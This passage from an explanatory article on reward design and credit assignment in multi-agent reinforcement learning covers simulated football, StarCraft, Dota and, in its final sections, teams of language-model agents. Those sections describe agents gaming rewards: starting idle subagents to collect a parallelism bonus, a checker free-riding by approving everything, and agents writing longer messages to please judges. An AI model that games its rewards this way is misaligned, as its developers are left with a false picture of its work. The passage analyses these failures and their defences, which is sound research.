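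COMA's results are weak evidence about counterfactual credit. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute its poor performance to learning only from fresh data, while the other learning methods reuse thousands of old episodes. More freedom in the decomposition didn't guarantee better play. QTRAN did well on the fixed records, but of the three easy battles Samvelyan and colleagues tried it in, it performed poorly in one and learned slowly in another.

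### Sharing the reward and averaging out the noise

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2022), Chao Yu and colleagues tested PPO with a team reward and no separate credit step on StarCraft battles, Google's football simulator, the card game Hanabi and a set of simple navigation tasks. With little tuning, PPO often matched or beat methods such as QMIX.

In MAPPO, the main version of learned credit assignment, a critic estimates how well the team should do from the current state. If the team does better than that, training reinforces what every agent just did, including the right winger who stood still. This works because the agents vary their actions at random. Over enough matches, standing still coincides with good and bad play by the others about equally often, so their influence averages out and leaves the effect of standing still.

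A shared signal is a noisy measure of each agent's contribution. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) splits that signal into the agent's own contribution and everyone else's. If ten agents add equal and independent amounts of variation, nine tenths of the variance in each agent's signal comes from the other nine. The noise is tolerable when a simulator can produce millions of steps at low cost, but collecting that much data on real robots would be much more expensive.

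Averaging can't help if there is almost no reward to average, as in Forced Coordination with the delivery reward alone. Learned decomposition has the same weakness. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained VDN, QMIX and MAPPO on three cooperative tasks with infrequent rewards, and all three methods learned slowly. VDN and QMIX began to improve much faster only a few hundred thousand steps after the experiment's step limit.

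### Learned credit can't repair the team reward

All these methods only divide the team reward they are given, so they can't remove the incentive that led the StarCraft team to keep its enemies alive. In their work on football, Li and colleagues replaced the learned mixing weights with a written formula, but their method has the same limit.

In the pass-or-chase game, even a small error in the team reward does harm. Suppose the designer adds the 0.05 chasing bonus to the team's reward and lets VDN divide the total. Early in training, the holder passes 10% of the time and the teammate runs 10% of the time. By the formula for the sum, VDN compares these averages:

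| Player | Action | Average team reward with the bonus | Average chance of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Pass | 0.093 | 0.048 |
| Holder | Shoot | 0.127 | 0.082 |
| Teammate | Run | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Teammate | Chase | 0.124 | 0.074 |

VDN divides the reward correctly with or without the bonus. With the bonus, it learns higher values for shooting and chasing, so the players keep choosing that pair of actions, which scores 8% of the time. If the bonus were removed, the teammate would learn to run, and the holder would then learn to pass.

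A difference reward has the same problem. If the designer calculates it from the total that includes the bonus, its factoredness is 1 when measured against that total but falls back to 1/2 when measured against goals.

In *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues combine difference rewards with potential-based shaping, which can add a designer's knowledge without changing the game's equilibria. They note that shaping normally needs task-specific knowledge. Several newer methods try to get that knowledge from a language model.

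### Potentials from a language model's rankings

Lin, Shi and colleagues ask a language model to look at a situation before and after a step and say which is better, from the point of view of one agent at a time. From thousands of these rankings, they train a network σᵢ that scores situations for agent i. The agent's reward for a step is

rᵢ = σᵢ(after) − σᵢ(before)

When one agent helps and another gets in the way, a single ranking for the whole team would be ambiguous. Separate rankings make it possible to reward the first agent and penalise the second.

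In one task, a green agent heals victims and an orange agent clears rubble, some of which blocks the way to a victim. Agents trained on the rankings reached the best return within about 210,000 steps, while those trained on the default team reward usually fell well short. Each method had only three training runs per task, so small differences in speed mean little.

The experiment also included rankings from a hand-written rule, which always sent the orange agent to the blocking rubble first. Agents trained on the rule's rankings learned slightly more slowly than those trained on GPT-4o's. The blocking rubble did matter most, but the orange agent sometimes came across harmless rubble on its way there, and clearing it at once would have been quicker than coming back later.

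But people had put strategy into the language model's prompt. They explained that the green agent goes first to victims it can already reach and waits for the orange agent to clear the other paths. They also marked which rubble blocked the only passage. In another task, where two agents must press two switches, they told the model to assume that the teammate would take the best action for the team. That assumption keeps an agent from hesitating over what its teammate might do, but it could mislead an agent whose teammate is still untrained.

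The language model's knowledge has gaps as well. GPT-4o struggled with the physics of a task in which five pistons push a ball, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave rankings too noisy to train a useful policy for the two switches. Asking the model several times reduces the damage, because when the answers conflict, the scores move closer together and the reward shrinks towards zero.

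The reward differs from the original form of potential-based shaping because it leaves out the discount factor and gives nothing to an agent that stays still, even if its teammate's move has changed its score. An agent whose score drops while it waits isn't penalized, but it can still be rewarded when it moves and the score rises. The rewards therefore don't always cancel over an episode, and the guarantee about equilibria doesn't fully apply.

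### Factors from a language model, weights from data

Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, divide the work differently. Their method, LaRe, has GPT-4o write a short program that turns each agent's observation and action into about five factors, such as distance to a target or risk of a collision. A network f then learns how to turn the factors into a reward for each step. Training adjusts f to minimise

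(R − Σ f(factors))²

where R is the team's return for the whole episode and the sum covers its steps and agents. The language model proposes what might matter, and the data determine how much it does.

In tests on two tasks with 6, 15 and 30 agents, where the only reward came at the end of an episode, LaRe beat earlier methods for spreading out such a reward. On some tasks, it did better than training on the true reward at every step. Performance fell significantly when every agent received the average of the agents' estimated rewards instead of its own. This is good evidence for assigning credit to each agent separately, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

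Unlike a fixed credit rule, LaRe can correct itself, because new episodes keep going into the data for f. If the agents find a way to earn a high estimated reward while the team does badly, the estimate won't match the team's return R in those episodes, and training can correct it. The correction depends on R, so any fault in R would carry over into the estimate.

The factors stay fixed during training, and they can be poor. For the predator task, their average correlation with the true reward was 0.12, compared with 0.50 for the navigation task. The appendix to *Latent Reward* (2024) prints a program for a single-agent task in which a simulated humanoid must stand up. One of the program's factors is supposed to measure whether the torso is upright, but it gives the same score to a torso that is upside down. The network can learn to ignore a bad factor, and in this case another factor records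 the height of the torso. But the network can't make up for a contribution that no factor records. If a football program measured only possession and distance from the ball, the network couldn't credit the winger's decoy run, however much data it had.

People still write the task description and explain what each number in the observation means. LaRe's theory also assumes that the true reward depends only on the chosen factors. A designer who writes a possession rule makes much the same assumption, although LaRe can include more factors and learns their weights.

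### Dividing one return over agents and time

TAR², from Kapoor and colleagues, uses no language model. It takes the single return R at the end of an episode and learns two sets of shares. One set divides R among the time steps, and the other divides each step's part among the agents:

rᵢ,ₜ = (agent i's share of step t) × (step t's share of the episode) × R

Each set of shares adds up to 1, so no reward is lost or counted twice. Suppose an attack earns 1. If the step with the decoy run gets 0.4 of that and the winger gets half of the step's share, the winger's reward for the run is 0.2. A network learns the shares from how well each agent's history and actions help predict the final result. The method relies on the human assumptions that the return can be broken into a sum of this kind and that the last step of an episode is a good guide to its total.

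Kapoor and colleagues argue that these rewards are a form of potential-based shaping and so preserve the best policies. But the potential in their proof contains R, which depends on the rest of the episode, so the potential isn't a fixed score attached to a state. It also doesn't return to a fixed value at the end. Over the episode, an agent collects its share of R, and that share can change with its policy.

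In their definition, each agent receives its share on top of the original reward. If the return is 10 and an agent's share is one tenth, the agent gets 11 in total. If another policy lowered the return to 9 but raised the agent's share to four tenths, the agent would get 12.6. The learned shares might never allow this, but requiring them to add up to 1 doesn't rule it out.

The published test of TAR² covers one battle, five marines against six, in a lightweight version of the StarCraft benchmark. After 2,000 episodes spent training only the reward network, TAR² did better than a single reward at the end and two other ways of spreading that reward over time, but worse than the benchmark's hand-designed reward for damage, kills and wins.

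## How can a designer find the failure and limit it?

Learned credit assignment doesn't repair a faulty bonus, and most projects in simulated football still write at least part of the reward by hand. Designers therefore need to catch bad rules and limit the damage, and six tests can help. The first two need no training, so it makes sense to start with them.

### Convert every bonus into goals or wins

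For each bonus, a designer can work out the most a team could collect in a match without scoring and divide it by the reward for a goal. The designer can then compare what a player earns for a single action with how much that action changes the team's chance of scoring. In the pass-or-chase game, a bonus worth 0.05 goals did harm because it was larger than the 0.02 goals the teammate lost by making the wrong choice.

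It is a warning sign if a team's bonuses over a match add up to nearly as much as it can earn from real goals, or if the bonus for one action outweighs that action's effect on scoring. Baghi and colleagues also trained a version of their football team with a curiosity bonus, which rewards players for reaching unfamiliar situations. In test matches, that version averaged about 17 completed passes and 0.02 goals per match. At 0.05 each, the passes were worth 0.87 goals.

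The conversion has to include any later adjustments to the reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a reward of 5 for winning and 6 for destroying an enemy barracks, but OpenAI's researchers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Half an hour into a game, destroying a barracks was worth about 1.3, or a quarter of a win.

This test is only arithmetic, so it needs no experimental support. A large number is a reason to look closer but not proof of a fault, since Zhao and colleagues' bonus of 0.8 for winning the ball worked well in one-against-one matches.

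### Check each term on situations with known answers

A designer can write down a dozen game situations in which the right answer is obvious, including some at the edges of the rule's conditions, then run the reward code on each and compare its output with the right answer. The rule fails if it ranks two situations in the wrong order or scores them the same when they should differ.

The football formula in *QLLM* has an edge of this kind. It gives the ball-holder a high score only when the ball is between 0.19 and 0.99 units from the goal, so it stops favouring possession when the ball gets closer than that. At 0.20 units, the holder's raw score is 8 and its mixing weight is over 99%. At 0.18 units, the raw score drops to 1, and if both teammates are 0.3 units from the goal, the holder's weight falls to about 39%.

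Possession is also harder to define than it sounds. In *MARLadona*, Li, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024) trained teams of simulated robots to play three-a-side football. A player owns the ball if the player is within 0.25 metres of it, no teammate is closer, and no opponent is within that distance. By this definition, nobody owns the ball during a long pass. The paper describes a bonus for approaching the ball when no teammate owns it, so a team's own pass could set all three players running after the ball. The paper's list of rewards also defines "Base2ball velocity" as speed towards the goal. This is probably a mistake in the list, but the same mistake in code would train a different behaviour.

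Urgun and Gungor's action-preference gap, which exposed the Overcooked bonus for picking up invalid soups, is a published version of this test.

### Train without the rule, then with equal and shuffled weights

The third test, which needs extra training runs, is to train some teams with the rule and some without it, using several random seeds for each and changing nothing else. The designer can delete the rule if the teams without it do just as well, and the rule is harmful if they do better.

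OpenAI's researchers found that one of the rules for their Dota agents was probably unnecessary. The agents tended to move as a group of five, which won fights but gave up resources elsewhere on the map. The researchers assigned each player to certain lanes, the paths between the two bases, and penalised it by 0.15 for each second outside them. Before any adjustments, the penalty for 33 seconds in the wrong lane was as large as the player's reward for a win. When the researchers compared training with and without lane assignments, the assignments made little difference.

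Equal weights are the natural baseline for testing a rule that sets mixing weights, because the team estimate needs weights of some kind and a designer can't just remove the rule. If the team does worse with the rule than with equal weights, the knowledge built into the rule is hurting the team.

The designer can test whether it matters who gets the large weight by shuffling the weights. With three attackers, the designer could calculate the weights as usual and then give each player's weight to the next player on the list, so that a teammate gets the ball-holder's weight. The weights are as uneven as before but no longer favour possession. If the team still learns equally well, the designer's football knowledge isn't what makes the formula work. Reshuffling at random on every step would be a poorer test, because it would also make the team estimate noisier.

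Removing a rule is standard practice in published experiments, but the case for equal and shuffled weights comes from how mixing weights work, not from a published result.

### Plot the team objective apart from the training return

During every run, a designer can plot goals or wins on one graph and the training return on another. A return that rises while the win rate stays flat or falls is a warning sign. This happened with the StarCraft team that kept its enemies alive.

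An agent can also improve without a noticeable change in its return. While debugging OpenAI's Dota system, one of the company's researchers set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the changed version won about 55% of its games against the unchanged one. The return stayed about the same, which the researchers believe is why training hadn't produced the improvement.

Win rates depend on the opponents. In Baghi and colleagues' training curves, the win rate drops sharply several times, often when training moves to a harder stage. Designers can avoid mistaking a harder stage for a worse agent by testing against fixed opponents. OpenAI rated its agents against 83 reference versions and recorded a rating after every 750 games. It takes about that many games per version to distinguish a 60% win rate from a 55% one with reasonable confidence.

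The designer should also plot the objective itself rather than a related statistic. Baghi and colleagues report that their curiosity bonus raised shooting accuracy from 5% to 18%. But teams with the bonus took one shot every nine matches, while teams without it took about two shots every three matches, so the higher accuracy didn't bring more goals.

### Change who receives the bonus

If each agent learns from its own reward, a designer can train one set of teams in which the player who performs the action gets the whole bonus, and another in which the team shares the same total bonus. A large gap in results means that some players need credit that the rule doesn't give them.

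Urgun and Gungor's Overcooked experiment is strong published support for this test. If the training method adds the agents' rewards together, which agent receives a reward shouldn't matter, so a difference larger than the usual variation between runs would point to a bug in the code.

### Measure what happens away from the ball

A team can win more often while some of its players do nothing useful, so the last test looks at the players without the ball. The best published examples come from a two-a-side football simulator built by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, gave players one bonus for running towards the ball and another for moving it towards the opponents' goal. They then used several measures of teamwork:

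- **Spread:** they recorded how often teammates were at least five metres apart. This fell early in training, when both players chased the ball, and rose later.
- **Long passes:** they counted passes of more than ten metres, which became much more common. The count of all passes stayed flat and would have hidden the change.
- **Attention to teammates:** they changed the teammate's position in what a player observed, left everything else alone, and measured how much the player's choice of action changed. The teammate's position came to matter more as training went on.
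- **A staged test:** they gave one player the ball, put both opponents in front of it, and placed a teammate in space on one side. Early in training, the players completed 0 passes in 100 attempts with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. Much later, they completed 76 and 56.

Signs of a failing rule include teammates who stay bunched together and a player whose actions hardly depend on where its teammates are. Seeing either sign early in training isn't enough reason to reject the rule, because these teams also began by chasing the ball.

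A designer can also replace one player with a stationary one and run the matches again. If the team scores just as often, the replaced player was probably lazy. This check applies the idea behind the difference reward to a trained team. It may miss the contributions of players who can cover for one another, so it helps to replace two at a time as well.

### Share individual rewards gradually

The remedy depends on which test fails. If changing the recipient makes a large difference, the designer can share the rewards. OpenAI's team spirit setting, τ, controls how much is shared, from 0, where players keep what they earn, to 1, where they all get the team average. If one of five players earns 10 and the others earn nothing, then with τ at 0.3 that player keeps 7.6 and the others get 0.6 each. With τ at 0.8, the player keeps 3.6 and the others get 1.6 each.

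OpenAI's researchers raised τ as the agents improved. In the original ten-month project, which ended in 2019, they raised it from 0.3 to 1. In a later, shorter run, they kept it at 0.3 until day 13, then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to raise it to 1, but before they did, the agents matched the version that had beaten the champions.

The evidence for this schedule is limited because OpenAI never ran the whole project with a fixed setting. The schedule may also interact with other parts of the game. In the later run, the agents got worse when they began using an item that players drop when they die and anyone can then pick up. In the original project, the researchers added this item only after raising τ to 1, and they suspect the order made the difference.

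In Overcooked, setting τ to 0.5 would change the 6–0 split of the ingredient bonus to 4.5–1.5, the split that worked. But a schedule that started τ at 0 would give the supplier none of the bonus at first, when it most needed a signal.

Sharing also doesn't remove a bad bonus. In the pass-or-chase game, full sharing would cut the teammate's bonus for chasing from 0.05 to 0.025. That is still more than the 0.02 the teammate loses by chasing when the holder shoots, so the bad equilibrium remains.

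### Let match results set the size of each bonus

Designers who don't know how large a bonus should be can use match results to set it, through population-based training. This method trains many agents at once, each with its own bonus weights, and periodically replaces weaker agents with slightly altered copies of stronger ones, so weights that help agents win tend to spread.

DeepMind used this method in two systems. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Players score by carrying the opponents' flag to their own base, and can tag opponents to send them back to theirs. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) adapted the method for their football teams.

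| | Capture the Flag | Two-a-side football |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the population | 30 | 32 |
| What the weights cover | 13 game events | Goals scored, goals conceded and two bonuses |
| Win-rate threshold for copying | 70% | 47% |
| What the weaker agent copies | The policy, all bonus weights and other training settings | The policy, and each weight or setting with a 50% chance |
| Chance of altering each value | 5% | 10% |
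| Size of the change | 20% up or down | 20% |
| Wait before the next change | 1,000 games | 400 million frames of learning |

Both systems estimated win rates from Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Between changes to its rewards, each agent trained on its current ones with ordinary reinforcement learning.

In both games, the weights shifted away from simple rewards for possession and proximity. The football population soon gave relatively less weight to running towards the ball. In Capture the Flag, agents at first put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag, which is much like a bonus for gaining possession. Later they lowered that weight and doubled both the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting opponents score.

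Jaderberg and colleagues also compared evolved weights with fixed ones by training two populations with the same network and method. One population kept the game's standard points, and the other evolved its own weights. In a test with two players and no opponents, the fixed-weight agents captured 14 flags per match and the evolved-weight agents captured 23. Evolution may not explain the whole gap, because the standard points ignored seven of the 13 events, including every goal by the opponents, while the evolved weights covered all 13 from the start. The test also measured how well teammates navigated a map together, not how well they did in real matches.

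In the football study, Liu, Lever and colleagues show that the weight on chasing the ball fell as teamwork improved. But they didn't train a team with bonuses whose weights stayed constant, so the study can't show whether evolving the weights improved teamwork.

The main drawback is the computing power required. In Capture the Flag, each of the 30 agents trained for two billion steps, with 1,920 copies of the game running at once.

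The method also fails if selection uses a proxy. If the program kept the agents with the highest training return instead of those that won most often, an agent could succeed by doubling its own bonus weights. Even match results can mislead when all the matches are within one population. In a tournament between DeepMind's football teams, team A won or drew 60% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71% against C, and C won or drew 65% against A. Which team looks strongest depends on how many teams of each type are in the tournament. A population could therefore evolve bonuses that produce agents that play well against each other but badly against outsiders.

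Jaderberg and colleagues add that selection is greedy, favouring whatever wins now, and that it is difficult to keep the population varied. The method can also adjust only those bonuses that someone has already written. If no bonus depends on decoy runs, no set of weights will reward them directly.

### Fade the bonuses out

A simpler approach is to use bonuses early and then remove them. Li, Bjelonic and colleagues first gave their robot footballers bonuses for running to the ball, moving it towards the goal, and keeping it in front of them where they could kick it. They removed all three permanently the first time the team won 75% of its matches against its training opponents. After that, the team received rewards only for goals, the ball leaving the pitch and collisions.

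The paper also reports on teams trained without bonuses and teams trained with permanent ones. Without bonuses, the players never reached the ball. With permanent bonuses, they learned to play reasonably well, but won only 12 and drew 5 of 100 matches against the team whose bonuses had ended. This is the most direct evidence that bonuses can be essential at first and harmful later. The paper doesn't test the three bonuses separately, so we can't tell which was harmful. It also doesn't report how much results varied across repeated training runs.

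The remedy is also cheap. The team trained for about 21 hours, and the method runs on a single consumer graphics card.

Removing a bonus all at once can disrupt training, because the agents' value estimates still include it. A designer could instead multiply the bonus by a number that falls slowly from 1 to 0, and pause the decrease if the win rate drops. OpenAI did something similar with new actions in Dota, using each one in a growing share of training games. If the agents got worse, it went back and increased the share more slowly. OpenAI didn't test this with fading bonuses, so it is a reasonable guess that the method would help there too.

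Fading the bonus fails if the team never reaches the threshold, which could happen if the bonus stops the team from winning. Fading may also come too late. In the version of the pass-or-chase game that has a bad equilibrium even without a bonus, players who had already settled into that equilibrium would stay in it after the bonus was gone.

Removing bonuses also does not prevent every unwanted behavior. Li, Bjelonic and colleagues' players still bunched together when the teams were larger, and often drifted aimlessly when the opponents had the ball far away.

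### Stop before the win rate falls

Early stopping can limit the failure without changing the reward. The designer saves a copy of the team at regular intervals and keeps the one that does best on the team objective. This would have preserved a good team of StarCraft agents.

The method can't produce a better team than the best one that appears during training. In the earlier example of a team trained for possession, the best saved copy would score 4 goals per 100 attacks, although a team using only patient build-ups would score 10.

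Choosing the best copy also biases its score upward. If a designer tests 50 copies in 100 matches each, and every copy has a true win rate of 60%, the best result will average about 71% through luck alone. The designer should test the chosen copy again in new matches before trusting its score. Early stopping does not protect against the failure if the designer chooses copies by training return.

The argument for early stopping here is based on the StarCraft training curves and the possession example, neither of which compares early stopping with another remedy.

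### Why keep a hand-written rule?

With all these risks, designers might prefer to reward agents only for winning. Often that doesn't work.

| Game | Result when agents were rewarded only for the final objective |
|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | The agents learned nothing |
| Overcooked, Forced Coordination | The return was zero in all five runs |
| Dota 2 | The agents consistently beat a scripted opponent, but learned much more slowly |

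The Dota result shows that bonuses aren't always essential. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how well the agents played when rewarded only for winning and losing. These agents were weaker at the start of a game but learned to coordinate fights later on. They had to plan for rewards about an hour ahead, while the agents with bonuses planned about three minutes ahead. The experiment was small, so we can't tell whether the agents without bonuses could have matched the version that beat the champions.

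Real robots need even more early guidance, because they have to learn to move as well as play. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained small humanoid robots to play one-against-one football. When they tried to teach everything at once, the robots either rolled along the ground or learned mainly to stand upright and never learned to score. The researchers instead trained getting up and scoring as separate skills, then combined them. They stopped pulling the robot towards those skills once it played well enough, which is another form of fading.

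The researchers also used several bonuses, including one for moving forward, and chose the weights through an extensive search. They suggest that population-based training might have made learning more stable. In early two-a-side trials, a robot learned to leave the ball alone when its teammate was closer, but the robots moved less nimbly.

Some useful behaviours don't need their own bonus. In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) trained similar robots that could see the pitch only through a camera on their heads. The robots learned to search for the ball and follow it with the camera, although no reward term specifically rewarded finding it. Their training built on the earlier two-stage method, so the result doesn't show that they could have learned this without any guidance.

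A hand-written rule is also easier to inspect than a learned one. A designer can read a line that gives a reward of 5 for picking up any soup and see that it ignores the recipe. If a neural network gave the same reward, the designer would have to find the fault by testing it. Evolved weights fall between the two, because anyone can read the 13 numbers in Capture the Flag but can't tell from them why each has its value.

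Recent football projects still rely heavily on fixed bonuses. Baghi and colleagues' August 2026 study keeps TiZero's rewards for possession and passing fixed throughout training. Players face harder opponents once they reach a required win rate, which rises from 55% to 75% over the early stages. Since the program already measures the win rate, fading the bonuses at the same thresholds would take little extra work.

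## Does the same failure appear when language models are trained in teams?

Developers who train language models in teams face the same difficulty as designers in simulated football. The final result gives agents little guidance about teamwork, so developers also reward an event that usually accompanies teamwork, such as starting several agents at once. Published work explains how a model could exploit that reward and how developers try to prevent this, but includes few measurements of how often models exploit it.

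In a common arrangement, one language model acts as the coordinator. It splits up a task, writes instructions for other models, called subagents, and combines their answers. Any of the models may also make tool calls, which are requests to run something like a web search or a piece of code. If a user asks for the founding dates of 40 companies, the coordinator might give ten to each of four subagents. If one subagent gets a date wrong, the final table is wrong, even though the other three made no mistakes.

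In a team of language models, the actions that need credit are messages and tool calls. The coordinator also chooses how many agents there are, a choice football players don't have. That choice is hard to credit, as Zhang (2026) explains in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. If a coordinator starts a subagent and the team succeeds, the record of the run doesn't show whether the team would have succeeded without the subagent.

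### Kimi K2.5's bonus for starting agents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model of the same name that can coordinate up to 100 subagents on one task. Moonshot trained only the coordinator and used fixed, earlier versions of the model as subagents, so it did not have to divide credit among them.

The coordinator's reward had three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

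The last term, r_perf, measures how well the team did the task. The first, r_parallel, rewards the coordinator for starting subagents. Moonshot added it to prevent "serial collapse", in which the coordinator does everything through a single agent and so never learns whether splitting the work would help.

But a coordinator can also earn r_parallel by starting subagents that do nothing useful, which *Kimi K2.5* calls "spurious parallelism". Suppose a right answer earns 1, each subagent earns a bonus of 0.01, and the coordinator can solve 60% of tasks alone. If it splits the work sensibly among four subagents, it solves 70% and earns 0.74 on average. If it works alone and starts 20 idle subagents, it earns 0.80. It could earn more by doing both, but starting idle subagents is much easier to learn than dividing a task well.

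Moonshot added r_finish, which rewards the share of subagents that complete their subtasks, to discourage empty parallelism. How well this works depends on what counts as completion. Zhang describes the term as rewarding subagents for reaching the end of their work. If nothing more is required, a subagent told to write one word would count as finished, while one given a hard search might not. The term would then favour trivial subtasks, although it would still discourage impossible ones.

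Moonshot also limited how long the team could take, using a measure called critical steps. For each stage of the work, this adds the coordinator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the coordinator takes one step to assign 12 one-step searches, the total is 13 with one subagent and 4 with four subagents that do three searches each. If one of the four does nine searches and the others do one each, the total is 10. The limit therefore rewards an even split. But adding 20 subagents that each take one pointless step would leave the total for the even split at 4, so the limit doesn't penalise creating subagents that do no useful work.

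During training, Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero so that the final model would learn from task performance alone. This is the same remedy as fading out a football bonus. It removes the reward for starting empty subagents but doesn't discourage the coordinator from starting them. A penalty for the subagents' computing would do that. Zhang also notes that a coordinator could fall back into working alone as the bonuses shrink.

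Moonshot also encouraged teamwork by training on tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within the step limit, such as searching many independent sources. Splitting the work improves the real result on these tasks, so the coordinator can learn to do it even without a bonus.

### What Moonshot observed

Moonshot reports that accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel both rose during training. In a post on the Kimi website, it calls serial collapse a "common failure mode", which suggests that its researchers had seen it. The technical report describes r_finish as a way to prevent empty parallelism, but gives no figures for how often the problem occurred with or without that term.

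In the finished system, the team outscored a single agent on two web-search tests. On WideSearch, which tests gathering many facts from the web, the team scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. The team also reached a given score three to four and a half times faster. On BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find online, the team scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. But the single agent failed automatically whenever its record of the task grew too long for the model to read. When Moonshot let it discard old material, it scored 74.9%, closing most of the gap.

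These comparisons show that a trained team can beat a single agent, but measuring what the bonuses contributed would require a comparison with a coordinator trained without them. Zhang notes that Moonshot hasn't published the schedule for reducing the bonus weights or enough detail for others to reproduce the training. We therefore can't tell how much of the rise in parallel work came from the bonus and how much came from parallel work being useful.

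### A bonus with a ceiling

In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a different bonus for parallel work to train ParaManager, a model with 4 billion parameters that coordinates larger models and tools. ParaManager has up to 12 rounds to solve a problem and can make up to four calls at once in each round.

A correct answer earns 1 point. The coordinator earns another 0.5 if it averages at least 1.25 calls per round, and another 0.5 if it uses at least three different tools. It can also earn up to 1 point for correctly formatted output and up to 1 for keeping its text short and its calls cheap.

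The bonus for parallel calls is large but capped, and five calls over four rounds earn all of it. Training compares eight attempts at the same problem, so once all eight meet the threshold, the bonus no longer favours any of them. An uncapped reward for each subagent would keep favouring whichever attempt started the most subagents.

The reward for economy also limits waste. Most calls to another model count as one unit, and each unit beyond eight, up to 16, lowers the reward by about 0.06. But running Python code adds no units, so a coordinator that normally makes one call per round could earn the bonus by adding a pointless Python call every four rounds.

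Yuan and colleagues tested the bonuses by training a version without them. It stopped improving earlier, ended with lower accuracy and soon settled on a narrow set of tools. This is better evidence than Moonshot provides, but Yuan and colleagues removed the bonuses for parallel calls and tool variety together, so we can't tell which one helped.

They also tested a version that had to make its calls one at a time. It averaged 66.5% over eight benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for the full system. On the mathematics problems, it took an average of 660 seconds instead of 529. Parallel calls were useful, but this doesn't show that the coordinator needed a bonus to learn to make them.

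Yuan and colleagues observed something close to serial collapse. When they skipped the stage in which the model first copies successful examples of coordination, reinforcement learning led it to avoid tools and answer directly in one turn. Its early calls often failed because it hadn't learned the required format, so trying to work with others brought little reward. Training on good examples first can therefore achieve some of what designers expect from a bonus.

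### Free riding and rewarded tool calls

Zhang's survey lists empty parallelism among five failures that recur in this research. For this failure, it cites Moonshot's work, which describes the problem and a defence but doesn't measure it.

Another problem is free riding. For example, one model might solve problems while another checks the answers. If the solver is right 90% of the time and careful checking would catch and correct half of its mistakes, careful checking raises the team's success rate from 90% to 95%. With only a shared reward, it takes about 220 runs with careful checking and 220 without for that gap to reach twice its standard error. If the checker also loses reward for writing long messages, it may get more reward by approving everything.

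For free riding, Zhang cites two training methods. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley values to estimate each agent's contribution. Dr. MAS adjusts rewards separately for each agent to make training more stable. Unstable training is a related but different problem, because a team can train stably while one member does nothing useful.

Rewarding every successful tool call is the closest match to football's bonus for every pass. Under such a rule, an agent can make many calls it doesn't need. The survey cites two systems, MATPO and Agent Lightning, that link the reward for a call to the success of the whole task, much like rewarding a pass only when it leads to a goal. Here too, Zhang describes the remedy but doesn't report how often the failure occurs.

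The other two failures concern language-model judges. Agents may write longer messages when a judge scores each one, and a judge from the same model family as the agents may drift with them until its scores mean little.

### Replaying the rest after changing one message

A team that communicates in text has a big advantage for credit assignment, because a developer who records everything the agents read can return to any point, change one message and let the team continue. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this in C3, a method they first released in March 2026 and describe in *The Trace Is the State*.

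Their main test has two agents. The Reasoner writes a plan for a mathematics problem, and the Actor writes the solution, which a program checks against the known answer. To find out how much a plan was worth, C3 does the following:

1. It runs the team and records what each agent reads and writes.
2. It returns to the moment before the plan and has the Reasoner write several alternatives from the same information.
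3. It lets the Actor finish the task several times from each plan and averages the results.
4. It gives each plan its own average minus the average for the other plans.

Suppose plan A leads to a right answer in three of four attempts and plan B in one of four. Plan A gets a credit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and plan B gets −0.5.

C3 then credits the Actor by comparing solutions that follow the same plan. A correct solution from plan A gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, because two of the other three attempts also succeeded, while one from plan B gets 1 because the other three failed. The Actor therefore gets more credit for succeeding with a bad plan than with a good one. With one shared score for each run, the Reasoner would be rewarded for plan B whenever the Actor succeeded despite it.

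C3 is related to the difference reward, but compares a message with alternatives the same agent might have written. Some methods delete the message instead. Chen and colleagues proved that deletion can bias the estimate by putting later agents in a situation they wouldn't normally face, and that more replays don't remove this bias.

One test compared C3's rankings of alternative messages with rankings based on 16 new replays of each message. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. With four replays per message, C3 reached 0.69, close to the 0.73 correlation between two separate sets of 16 replays. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, and it remained below C3 even with four times as much data.

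They then trained the two-agent team with each of three kinds of credit, using the same number of runs per problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four sets of mathematics problems, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Source of credit | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | A critic's estimate | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | One score for the whole run | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
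| C3 | Replays | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

Most of the improvement is on MATH500. The teams already scored above 92% on two of the other sets, and AIME has only 30 problems. This test also limited answers to 512 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In another test, with a limit of 2,048 tokens and a partly different set of problems, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 percentage points and MAPPO by 1.2, with one training run each. C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO in that test, because it reuses everything written before the message it changes.

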